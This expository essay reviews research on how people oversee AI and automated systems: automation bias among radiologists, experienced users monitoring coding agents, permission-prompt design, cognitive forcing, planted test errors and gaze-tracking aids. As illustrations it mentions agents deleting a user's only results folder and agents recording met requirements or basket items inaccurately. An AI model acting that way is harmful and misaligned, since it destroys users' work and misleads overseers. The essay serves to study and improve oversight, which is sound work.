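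Gegenfurtner, Lehtinen and Säljö (2011) found similar differences in a meta-analysis that pooled 296 effect sizes from eye-tracking studies in fields including medicine, sport and transport. The studies covered 819 experts, 187 people of intermediate skill and 893 novices. Experts had shorter fixations and looked more at relevant areas and less at redundant ones. They also reached relevant information sooner and made longer jumps between fixations. The size of the differences depended on the field, the task and the kind of image.

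According to the meta-analysis, some of this advantage comes from experts taking in more from outside the centre of their gaze. An expert may therefore need fewer direct looks at a cue than a novice. If an eye-tracking audit required every overseer to look at the folder name for two seconds, it could fail an expert who read it in half a second and pass a novice who stared at it without understanding it.

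Most of this research concerns people interpreting images or scenes without a machine suggesting an answer. It suggests that experts can find a decisive cue faster than novices, but it does not establish whether they use that ability when a system has already proposed an answer.

### How experienced people read a cue

With experience, people can also come to recognise a situation instead of analysing it. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* gives the example of a pilot deciding when to start a descent. A novice combines calculations with what he sees outside the aircraft, while an experienced pilot may look out of the window and recognise when the situation "looks right".

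Recognition is fast and often accurate if the person has seen many similar situations and learned how they turned out. It works less well for an error that barely changes the overall picture. The wrong `<=` in the timetable function looks much like correct code, and an experienced programmer who recognises the general pattern may skim past it. A novice reading one character at a time might notice the symbol but not know that it is wrong. To catch the error, the experienced programmer has to recognise that people often confuse `<` and `<=` in this kind of code, and slow down.

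### Expertise reduces deference but does not remove it

Domain knowledge should help people reject a system's bad advice, because they can compare the advice with their own judgment. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a test of this by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and classify them on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image is. Each image came with a category supposedly suggested by a new AI system but actually chosen by the experimenters. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

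| Radiologists | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, but they still misclassified over half of those mammograms. None of them had used this "AI" before, so their advantage must have come from knowledge of mammograms or practice at reading them. They also did as well as the others when the suggestions were correct, so they were not simply ignoring the advice.

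The fall in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions doesn't measure how much harm the wrong advice did, because these figures include no comparison with unaided readings. The radiologists might have misclassified some of the 12 mammograms without any advice, and the correct suggestions probably helped them on the other 28. As Sánchez points out, the suggestions were also wrong far more often (12 in 40) than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

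#### A test with a commercial system

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used real output from a commercial AI that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, once with the AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm. The middle columns of the table show how often radiologists rated those places "certainly not" an aneurysm, and the last two give their average reading times for all the scans.

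| Radiologists | "Certainly not", without AI | "Certainly not", with AI | Time without AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63% | 23% | 228 s | 164 s |
| Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% | 157 s | 126 s |
| Very experienced | 63% | 63% | 154 s | 118 s |

The false alarms made the inexperienced radiologists much more suspicious. They recommended a further MRI scan for 21 of the 30 false alarms they rated, compared with 9 without the AI. The very experienced radiologists were no more suspicious overall, although they read the scans 23 per cent faster with the AI. Each group had only three radiologists, so one unusually cautious or trusting person could have changed the result considerably.

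Expertise helped more here than in the mammogram experiment, perhaps because the errors were easier to check. The AI marked a particular spot, and a specialist could look at it and see an ordinary loop in a vessel. A wrong BI-RADS category is harder to check because the correct category may be debatable.

The AI also helped the inexperienced radiologists, who found 69 per cent of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. A hospital that withdrew the AI to protect these radiologists from false alarms would lose that benefit, and a missed aneurysm may do far more harm than an unnecessary scan.

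But the experiment apparently included no scan on which the AI missed an aneurysm, so it could not show whether reading faster made the radiologists more likely to overlook one that the AI had missed. Many of the radiologists assumed that the developer had designed the AI to miss very little, and they were not much concerned about what it might miss.

#### When the system misses something

Experts may find it harder to catch a missing alert than a false one, because only a false alert gives them a particular place to apply their knowledge. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 71 per cent without prompts and 39 per cent with them.

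Gommers and colleagues found that radiologists performed better on average with an AI, but their results did not show how well the radiologists detected cancers the AI failed to mark. The screening readers' results suggest that detection of such cancers can fall sharply, even among professionals. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the figures can't be used to estimate how many cancers would go undetected in routine screening.

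#### Separating training from years of work

Researchers can study domain knowledge among people who have never used a system before. In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues (2024) had 133 nurses and 77 physicians judge from photographs whether the skin at the edge of a wound had softened from too much moisture. Each participant judged six photographs alone and then six with an AI's recommendation, which was wrong for half of the second six.

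Clinicians with certified training in wound care agreed with 29 per cent of the wrong recommendations, and the others agreed with 46 per cent, counting "not sure" as half an agreement. Clinicians who had done better on the first six photographs also agreed less often with wrong recommendations. Age had no clear effect. Clinicians under 40 agreed with 38 per cent on average, and those aged 40 or over agreed with 40 per cent. This suggests that years of work protect clinicians from wrong advice only if they learn the relevant skill.

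The clinicians chose whether to take the training, so those who took it may already have been more interested in wounds or better at judging them. A person can also agree with a wrong recommendation because she independently made the same mistake. More knowledgeable people make fewer such mistakes, so they would agree less with wrong advice even if everyone ignored the AI.

Other experts also follow bad advice despite evidence against it. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots used aids that gave information about ice on the aircraft. When the information was wrong, the pilots performed worse than without any aid, mainly because they followed the aid even though the aircraft's motion, which they could feel, contradicted it.

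### How familiarity can make oversight worse

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their 2010 review that complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. This fits their view that complacency depends on attention rather than skill, since an expert with several tasks also has to leave something unwatched.

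Kücking and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Bailey and Scerbo in which long experience with the same reliable system contributed to greater trust and worse performance. So practice with a system can offset some of the help that domain knowledge gives in catching its errors. A radiologist who would have rejected a wrong mark in her first week with a system may accept it after a year in which the marks were nearly always right.

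Familiarity could also help, depending on what the user has learned. If the biologist knows that her agent tends to delete too much but writes reliable tests, she can check deletions carefully and spend less time on tests. If she knows only that it is "usually right", she will check everything less. After a long run of success, she will mostly have learned that the agent is usually right, because she has seen no errors that show where it is weak. The students who saw the life-support aid fail early had at least learned that it could fail, and they went on to check more.

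Her experience also covers only the tasks she has given the agent and the version she has used. When the developer replaces the underlying model, her record of harmless prompts becomes less relevant, but the prompts look the same and she still clicks "Allow" out of habit.

Knowing about AI in general does not replace knowing when a particular system fails. In a trial described by Sánchez, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from a language model. Physicians whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. Because all the physicians had taken the course, we can't tell from the trial whether it helped, only that it did not fully protect them from the errors.

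Regular use of a system may also erode domain knowledge or monitoring skill. Budzyń and colleagues, whose study Sánchez summarises, compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland did without AI before and after their clinics introduced a system that detects growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the change and 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after.

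The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to draw their attention to growths, and so searched less well when it was off. But the researchers did not assign anyone at random, and the patients examined without AI after the change may have differed from those examined before it. If further studies confirm the decline, an organisation that relies on experts to catch an AI's mistakes will have to consider whether using the AI is weakening the skill those experts need.

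### What experienced users of coding agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with about 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops by itself or the user interrupts it. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to letting the agent work and intervening when necessary, and that this indicates some form of active monitoring.

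The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same results as showing that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Their rate of 9 per cent is nearly double the novices' 5 per cent, but they still leave 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted. That is not alarming in itself, because half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds and many probably give the user no reason to step in.

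Part of the increase may come from users changing how they stop the agent. Users who approve each action can refuse it at the prompt, but those who have turned prompts off have to interrupt. Suppose each turn contains five prompts and a user refuses 3 per cent of prompts, the overall rate Anthropic reported in August. If her refusals were independent, she would refuse at least one action in about 14 per cent of turns. If she then turned prompts off and interrupted 9 per cent of turns, she would be stopping the agent in fewer turns than before, even though her interruption rate had risen.

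The increase also doesn't show that the people who turned off the prompts were the ones interrupting. More than half of the experienced users' sessions did not use full automatic approval, and many of the interruptions may have come from those sessions. If so, the figures combine users who watch closely with users who hardly watch. Comparing interruption rates in sessions with and without automatic approval would help settle this.

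Users who reach 750 sessions are also unusual. They had to start about five sessions a day to do so within five months of signing up. People who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it, leaving those who trusted it from the start. And a user's later sessions may involve a newer model, which could deserve more trust.

The reasons for interruptions are only slightly more informative. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Other users wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed what they wanted. Some corrections may have prevented serious harm, but a user who interrupts to say which database to use is not necessarily checking for dangerous actions.

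Oversight can also be good when interventions fall. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have had fewer mistakes to correct, or they may have missed more of the mistakes that remained, and the number of interventions would fall in either case.

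### Neglect or skill?

Suppose two experienced users have turned off permission prompts. One is working on a copy of her data and follows the agent's output, ready to stop it if it opens an unexpected folder. The other turned off the prompts because they annoyed him, and he is at lunch while the agent runs. Both logs would show full automatic approval and might show no interruptions.

The first user may be making a skilled choice and overseeing the agent better than when she approved every command. The copy lowers L in the checking threshold, so most individual checks are no longer worth making, and she can use the time saved to follow the agent's overall direction.

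Watching an agent's output instead of approving each action beforehand works only if the overseer can act in time. If the agent runs `rm -rf results` on her only copy, the files may be gone before she has finished reading the command. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions on its public API, the service through which other companies use its models, appear irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions in a day would take about four such actions, and for those, watching is a poor replacement for prior approval. The estimate comes from Claude's classification of individual actions, often without the full context.

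Complex work makes both forms of oversight harder. On the public API, Claude judged that a human was involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may give agents more of the complex work. Either could be true, but complex tasks also create more chances for mistakes that a person watching the output would not understand.

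Researchers would need to know which turns had gone wrong, and whether users interrupted those more often than others, to tell neglect from skill. Suppose 2 per cent of turns contain a serious error. A skilled monitor who interrupts 60 per cent of the bad turns and 8 per cent of the good ones interrupts about 9 per cent overall. Someone who interrupts 9 per cent of both has the same overall rate but isn't detecting errors.

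Researchers could also plant an error in a safe copy of a user's project, then measure how long after its first visible sign the user interrupts the agent and whether the interruption comes before the damage. They could randomly assign the same experienced people to approve each action in some sessions and monitor the agent in others, to separate the effect of the approval method from differences between users. They should also follow new users for several months, because comparing today's novices with today's experts leaves out people who stopped using the agent.

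Manual approval may be a low standard to compare monitoring against. When Anthropic's testers approved commands manually, they caught so few of the planted dangerous ones that experienced users who monitored instead could miss most errors and still do better.

Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It also argues that the focus should be on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene effectively. The testers' results support the first claim. But experienced users' preference for monitoring is weak evidence that they monitor effectively. That preference is also becoming harder to measure, because the classifier is now the default for many Claude Code users, so a session without prompts no longer shows that the user chose to do without them.

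Even an attentive expert will intervene only when something looks wrong to her. Even a user with many sessions of experience would see no reason to interrupt over a silent defect, such as the missing refunds, unless she knew enough about the billing rules to ask about refunds.

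## Designs that change what overseers check

The biologist will approve a deletion that looks right to her, however long she has used the agent. Designers have tried to help people like her by asking them about fewer actions, making the important evidence easier to reach, slowing them down before they accept, and showing them beforehand how the system fails. These designs act on different steps between the cue and the decision, and several have changed how people check without clearly raising the number of errors they catch.

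### Asking about fewer actions

Software can ask a person to approve a whole plan, or only the risky actions, and leave the rest to an automated check. Microsoft's Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, asks the user to edit or approve its plan before it starts, and has to ask again before it does something irreversible.

The checking threshold shows why this might work. In the earlier example, one command in a thousand was harmful, and it was worth spending up to 18 seconds checking each command. Suppose a filter passes 90 per cent of the harmful commands and 1 per cent of the harmless ones to the biologist. She sees about 11 of every 1,000 commands, and roughly one in 12 of those is harmful. It is then worth spending up to about 25 minutes on each command she sees, enough to open the folder, reread her request and go through a script.

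With this filter, the overseer never sees 10 per cent of harmful commands. This matters little if she would have missed most of them. Suppose that, like Anthropic's testers, she would catch 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands when every command needs her approval. With the filter, she does equally well if she catches 15.1 per cent of the dangerous commands it passes on. An overseer who would catch 95 per cent without the filter must do worse with it, because only 90 per cent reach her.

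A filter that good may be hard to build. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, collected 100 real coding sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent decided. They gave language models the record up to the objection and asked them to find the decision that needed checking and the evidence for it. None of the eight models scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures, even when the researchers organised the record for them. In another experiment, the researchers hid changes in software that still passed its tests, and the best score on any measure was 0.73. The researchers evaluated the models alone in both experiments, so the results don't show how well a person would judge the decisions a model picked out.

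Approving a plan has a different weakness, because the agent makes some decisions only after it starts work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had people ask Magentic-UI how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of 12 attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. A user reading the plan could not have caught this, because the agent had not yet discovered that the price was missing. The researchers also cite He and colleagues, who found that involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

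An overseer who approves the plan and leaves also stops following the work. Most people in this study wanted to do something else while the agent ran, but several found its record repetitive and hard to follow when they came back to it. When an agent then interrupts to ask about a risky action, the overseer may have forgotten the earlier steps that make it risky.

### Making the decisive cues easier to reach

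The aquarium task was part of the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In that study, participants ran three tasks at once, and Magentic-UI showed them every step in words, with summaries and screenshots. Ten of the 12 aquarium attempts ended with a wrong answer. Three participants noticed that the agent had estimated the child's price, but none of them reached the correct answer. In another task, a participant ordering a pizza with side dishes read in the log that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

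The cues were available in both tasks, but people had to find them in a long record. The second study therefore tested three shorter summaries of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A paragraph cited screenshots for its statements. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family was not bringing guests.

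| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 s |
| Citations | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

The specification did best but took over two minutes longer. This is weak evidence for the specification, because each summary came with its own tasks, and the errors in the specification tasks may have been easier to spot. People's written explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a reasonable process and still read the wrong price, so a flowchart of the process can reassure people without exposing the error.

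For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full record. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, using this interface for four and the original for the other four.

Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 with the old one. The averages in the paper imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the two extra correct judgments came from accepting right answers.

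The new interface may have saved time: when participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with it and 271 with the old one, although with 13 cases each this could be chance. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. That difference is only just distinguishable from chance, but it is worrying because a confident overseer has less reason to check again.

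The ticks may explain this, because the researchers placed them by hand to match the agent's own record. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. Checking an answer against such a tick therefore verifies it no better than rereading the agent's explanation. Some benefit of the interface may also have gone undetected, because participants could use the web freely and many redid the task themselves. Several said they would not bother to do this at work.

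#### Explanations that point to the evidence

An explanation can direct the overseer to evidence that doesn't depend on the system. Han, Ouyang and colleagues tested this in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) with 56 clinically trained people, from medical students to senior physicians. Each examined 24 chest X-rays for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. An AI gave a recommendation for each X-ray, and six of the recommendations were wrong.

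Half of the participants had a "View evidence" button that opened a card naming the part of the X-ray to check and the signs to look for there, such as a blunted angle at the bottom of the lung. The card gave no diagnosis, confidence score or highlighted image, so participants had to go back to the X-ray to use it. Unlike the explanations in the intensive-care study, the card directed participants to the part of the X-ray where they could see whether the AI was right.

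Eye-tracking glasses recorded how often participants looked back and forth between the recommendation and the X-ray. When the AI was wrong, those with the button did so 8.5 times per X-ray on average, compared with 6.0 for the others. They also looked at the X-ray for longer, 5.1 seconds instead of 4.3. The averages suggest that they took only about a second longer per X-ray.

Participants with the button rejected 56.5 per cent of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51.2 per cent in the other group. The difference is nine rejections in 168 trials, and Han and colleagues do not claim it as an improvement. They judged the answers by the labels in a public collection of X-rays, not by a fresh diagnosis, so a few "wrong" recommendations may have been right. The button very probably changed where people looked, but someone who finds the right part of the X-ray also has to recognise what is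 there. Participants with the button still failed to reject over two-fifths of the wrong recommendations.

A cue that is easy to reach may help only if it is also easy to judge. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. This fits the threshold p × d × L > c, because an explanation that doesn't make checking easier gives people no new reason to check. Finding the true price of the aquarium passes meant visiting the website and repeating much of the agent's work.

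Making an explanation pleasant to read is a different aim from helping overseers find errors. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* describes an experiment in which 22 clinicians diagnosed lung diseases with explanations in several formats. The format affected their speed, mental effort and trust, but had no clear effect on their accuracy. The clinicians trusted highlighted text most and preferred it to the other formats, so a designer who relied on users' ratings would probably choose it without knowing whether it helped anyone find errors.

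### Warnings that change their appearance

People respond less to a prompt the more often they see it, even if it is well designed. Psychologists call this habituation. If every permission prompt looks the same, the biologist may recognise its shape and click before reading the folder's name. One remedy is to vary the prompt's colour, layout or movement so that it keeps attracting her attention.

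Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues tested whether people pay more attention to computer security warnings that change their appearance. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), they recorded people's brain activity and eye movements over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings fell with repetition and recovered only partly overnight, but it fell much less for warnings that changed their appearance. They then ran a three-week experiment in which people installed apps on their phones. Participants heeded the permission warnings less as the weeks passed, but those who saw changing warnings continued to heed them more than those who saw standard ones.

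This is better evidence than most designs in this field have, because it covers several weeks and includes behaviour outside the laboratory. But people should heed a warning only if it is correct. Nearly all of the biologist's prompts concern harmless commands, so a design that made her refuse more commands of every kind would waste her time. She needs to notice the folder's name before deciding.

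Changing the layout could also make the folder's name harder to find, because regular users know where the prompt usually shows it. Keeping the name in one place and varying the colours around it would be safer. Variation also doesn't reduce the number of prompts. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of how people and AI systems fail together, describes how excessive warnings lead users to ignore critical information, and how constantly checking AI output can wear people out.

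### Making people think before they accept

The biologist may read the folder's name and still accept the agent's explanation without thinking. Cognitive forcing designs delay or withhold a system's answer so that people have to think for themselves first. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They analysed answers from 199 people recruited online, who looked at photographs of meals and chose an ingredient to replace and a substitute that would cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates.

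In the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to click a button to see them, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
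| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled people's success rate when the AI was wrong. But people did much better on the same meals with no AI, so forcing undid only part of the harm from the AI's errors.

Forcing also made almost no difference over all the meals, so it must have made people do worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases people picked the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time if they saw the AI's answer at once and 67 per cent with forcing. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that forcing made people reject some good advice along with the bad. That would be worthwhile for deletions, where a mistaken approval does far more harm than a mistaken refusal, but not for most other commands.

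Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. Participants who trusted the AI more, or said they would like to use the system often, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose between these designs by asking its customers might therefore choose the one that protected them least from the AI's mistakes.

#### Forcing in a permission prompt

A 30-second wait on each of the biologist's thirty prompts would take 15 minutes. In the example where an average command justified 18 seconds of checking, even a check that exposed every harmful command would justify only 36 seconds per command. The wait would therefore be worthwhile only if it made her catch more than five-sixths of the harmful commands she would otherwise approve. That is unlikely, because she can spend the 30 seconds on her article.

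She also can't decide about a command before she has seen it, but the software could first ask her which folders the clean-up is allowed to touch. If she named only the test folders, a request to delete `results` would conflict with her answer. According to *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, explanations may encourage people to search for evidence that agrees with the system. Asking her first would let her compare the command with her own intention before the agent's reason could influence her.

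*AI Help Me Think but for Myself* compared two AIs that helped people make investment decisions. One built on people's own reasoning, and the other simply made recommendations. The first led to slightly better outcomes, but the second took less effort and gave people more new ideas.

#### Where forcing fails

Withholding part of an explanation can remove information people need to check a suggestion. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), De Jong and colleagues had 264 people look for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correct spelling and grammar. Each person saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation meant to make them work out the rest, or a full explanation. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Withholding part of the explanation therefore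 seems to be a mistake for tasks like these, where a full explanation makes the answer easy to check.

Forcing can also fail altogether. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by an AI's recommendations, particularly among people who score low on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys demanding thought. De Jong and colleagues likewise found that high scorers benefited more from explanations. These designs may therefore be least helpful to the people most inclined to click without thinking.

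*Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse, including alert fatigue among physicians. This risk is hard to assess because, as de Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, researchers have mainly evaluated forcing within single sessions. Over a week, someone may start answering even a thoughtful question about her folders by reflex.

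### Preparing the overseer

An organisation can also change what overseers expect, rather than what the screen shows, so that they look for errors without a prompt from the software. The easiest way is to tell them that the system makes mistakes.

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested such a warning with 93 people, most of them students, who acted as recruiters. An AI dashboard rated ten applicants for each of two jobs, and participants chose five for each. The researchers planted three errors per job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated a third because it did not recognise an academic title.

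One group received only basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. A third read that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to explain it.

For the first job, the warned group opened an average of 15.2 pages of detail about applicants' education, abilities and personality, compared with 8.3 in the group with basic instructions. But they did not choose clearly better applicants. On average, they picked 4.4 of the five suitable applicants for the first job, compared with 4.1, and 4.4 for the second, compared with 4.5. They still rated their own decisions more highly. Telling people they were responsible had no clear effect on their checking or their choices.

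The task may have been too easy to show a benefit, since every group averaged more than four out of five. The warning was also vague. For the second job, checking clearly increased only for transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, where the planted errors were not visible. In both tasks, people who opened more of the pages that contained the errors tended to choose better. A warning that named the likely errors might therefore have worked better than general advice to check everything.

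Kupfer and colleagues also describe earlier flight simulations in which people who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify did better than people who were only prompted to verify. Two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, which suggests that a second overseer gives little extra protection if both rely on the same machine.

#### Training with real failures

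People may check an automated aid more thoroughly after seeing it fail than after only being warned that it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to use a diagnostic aid in a simulated process-control system. During training, some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could fail. Those who saw the failures later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they still did not check everything they should have.

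Similarly, an early failure in the later life-support experiment made students less likely to accept the final wrong diagnosis. In terms of the checking threshold, a failure during training raises the person's estimate of p, the chance that the next proposal is wrong. If the failure also shows her which reading revealed the error, it raises d, because she knows where to look.

A trainer could have new users of a coding agent work on a copy of a project while the agent deletes a file that the request did not cover. This would take perhaps half an hour and put nothing at risk, but users who learned about deletions this way might still miss an upload that included a password file. The lesson may also fade. Among the programmers who had to find silent defects, the extra care that followed a visible failure seemed to disappear after a single correct task.

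#### Planted errors as continuing practice

Airport baggage screening deals with fading by continuing training on the job. Software known as threat image projection inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. After each of these bags, a message tells the screener that it was a test and whether she found the weapon. She gets regular practice at finding weapons, which she might otherwise never see, and her employer gets a record of how often she finds them.

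The practice matters because people tend to miss rare things. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. The researchers later found that short bursts of searching with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced the misses. People who expect more targets also report more targets that are not there, so a security officer would have to open more harmless bags.

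Kupfer and colleagues suggest doing the same with AI decision support, by programming errors into the system and pointing them out when users overlook them. They did not test the idea. A coding agent could show the biologist a harmful command that it would never run. If she saw thirty prompts a day and one in every 200 was planted, she would meet a planted command about once a week. A real harmful command would appear about once a month if one prompt in a thousand is harmful. She would find out at once if she missed a planted command, but she would seldom find out that quickly about a silent defect.

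Commands planted to test a user would have to be as hard to recognise as real mistakes. If they all deleted the home directory, the user would learn to spot that command and might become no better at noticing `rm -rf results`. They would also have to fit the user's project, because a command about a folder that doesn't exist would be obvious. Good ones are hard to write for the same reason that nobody can list every error a coding agent might make. Some users may also resent software that tries to trick them while they are working.

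### Systems that respond to gaze

If an eye tracker can detect that the biologist has not looked at the folder's name, software could highlight the name before she clicks, or disable the "Allow" button until she has looked at the name. Pointing-and-calling tries to make people look by giving them a rule, whereas this software would check automatically whether they had looked.

*GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that uses a webcam to estimate which lines of code a developer has looked at and for how long. It can tint those lines, fade the code she has viewed or dim everything around the block she is reading. It can also turn the places she has viewed into a review, with notes and marks that she adds. A developer about to accept an agent's changes could use the tint to find a function she had skipped.

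Albarazi and colleagues present no experiment with participants and do not claim that the tool improves code review. They have not yet established how well it identifies individual lines during natural reading. Because a webcam tracker can be off by several lines, the software could tint a line the developer never looked at and lead her to skip it. Even a perfect tracker would tint the faulty `<=` in the timetable function if the developer looked at it without noticing the error.

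The paper compares GazeAide's features with those of other gaze-aware tools, including one that shows code reviewers where their colleagues are looking. The comparison doesn't cover whether the tools help people find errors.

Drivers have tested a system that acts on gaze, though for a different purpose. In Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), *Adaptive automation*, 31 people drove a simulated car and changed a CD whenever they heard a beep. In one condition, they steered throughout. In another, the car took over the steering when they had looked away from the screen for 1.5 seconds. In the third, the car steered until they looked away, then handed the steering back to try to return their attention to the road.

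| Condition | Median of each driver's largest distance from the lane centre |
|---|---|
| Driver steers throughout | 2.49 m |
| Car takes over from a distracted driver | 1.67 m |
| Car hands steering to a distracted driver | 3.14 m |

Taking over from distracted drivers kept the car closer to the middle of the lane, and 22 of the 31 drivers preferred it. But drivers also looked away more, apparently because they relied on the backup. Handing back the steering did not have the intended effect, as drivers looked away slightly more than when they steered throughout. The large deviations in that condition may be partly due to the simulator, whose steering wheel was not always centred when drivers got control back.

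Cabrall and colleagues' experiment shows that people may look less when they know that a system that responds to their gaze will compensate. A developer who expects her code editor to point out any code she has skipped might likewise read less carefully the first time. The experiment does not show whether such a system helps people notice a machine's mistakes, because the researchers measured how well the car stayed in its lane and the automatic steering never failed.

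Unlike a car, a coding agent can usually stop and wait safely. Researchers could give some developers a display that uses a webcam and tints to show which code they have viewed, give others an ordinary editor, plant a silent defect in each project, and compare how many defects each group fixed. A third group would see tints placed at random. If that group did as well as the first, the benefit would have come from the reminder to look around, which doesn't require a webcam.

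## Whether attention records can prove that oversight took place

An editor that tints the code a developer has viewed could also save a record of where she looked, and a permission prompt could log whether the biologist opened the folder. If the agent deletes `results` with her approval, her institute might check the log to see whether she reviewed the command or only clicked "Allow". Regulators and courts may want to know the same about an official who confirms a face match or a bank employee who approves a credit decision.

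### What European law requires

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the provider that develops a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable those people to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of the possibility of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended to July 2026.

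These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them from 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for systems that serve as safety components. An ordinary coding agent like the biologist's probably falls outside both groups.

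Article 14 does not require anyone to record what an overseer examined. Its closest requirement concerns remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd to a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the organisation acts on it, unless the law treats this as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, on record-keeping, the system must be able to log who those people were, when it was in use, which database it searched and which input produced the match. The log doesn't have to show whether either person compared the two faces.

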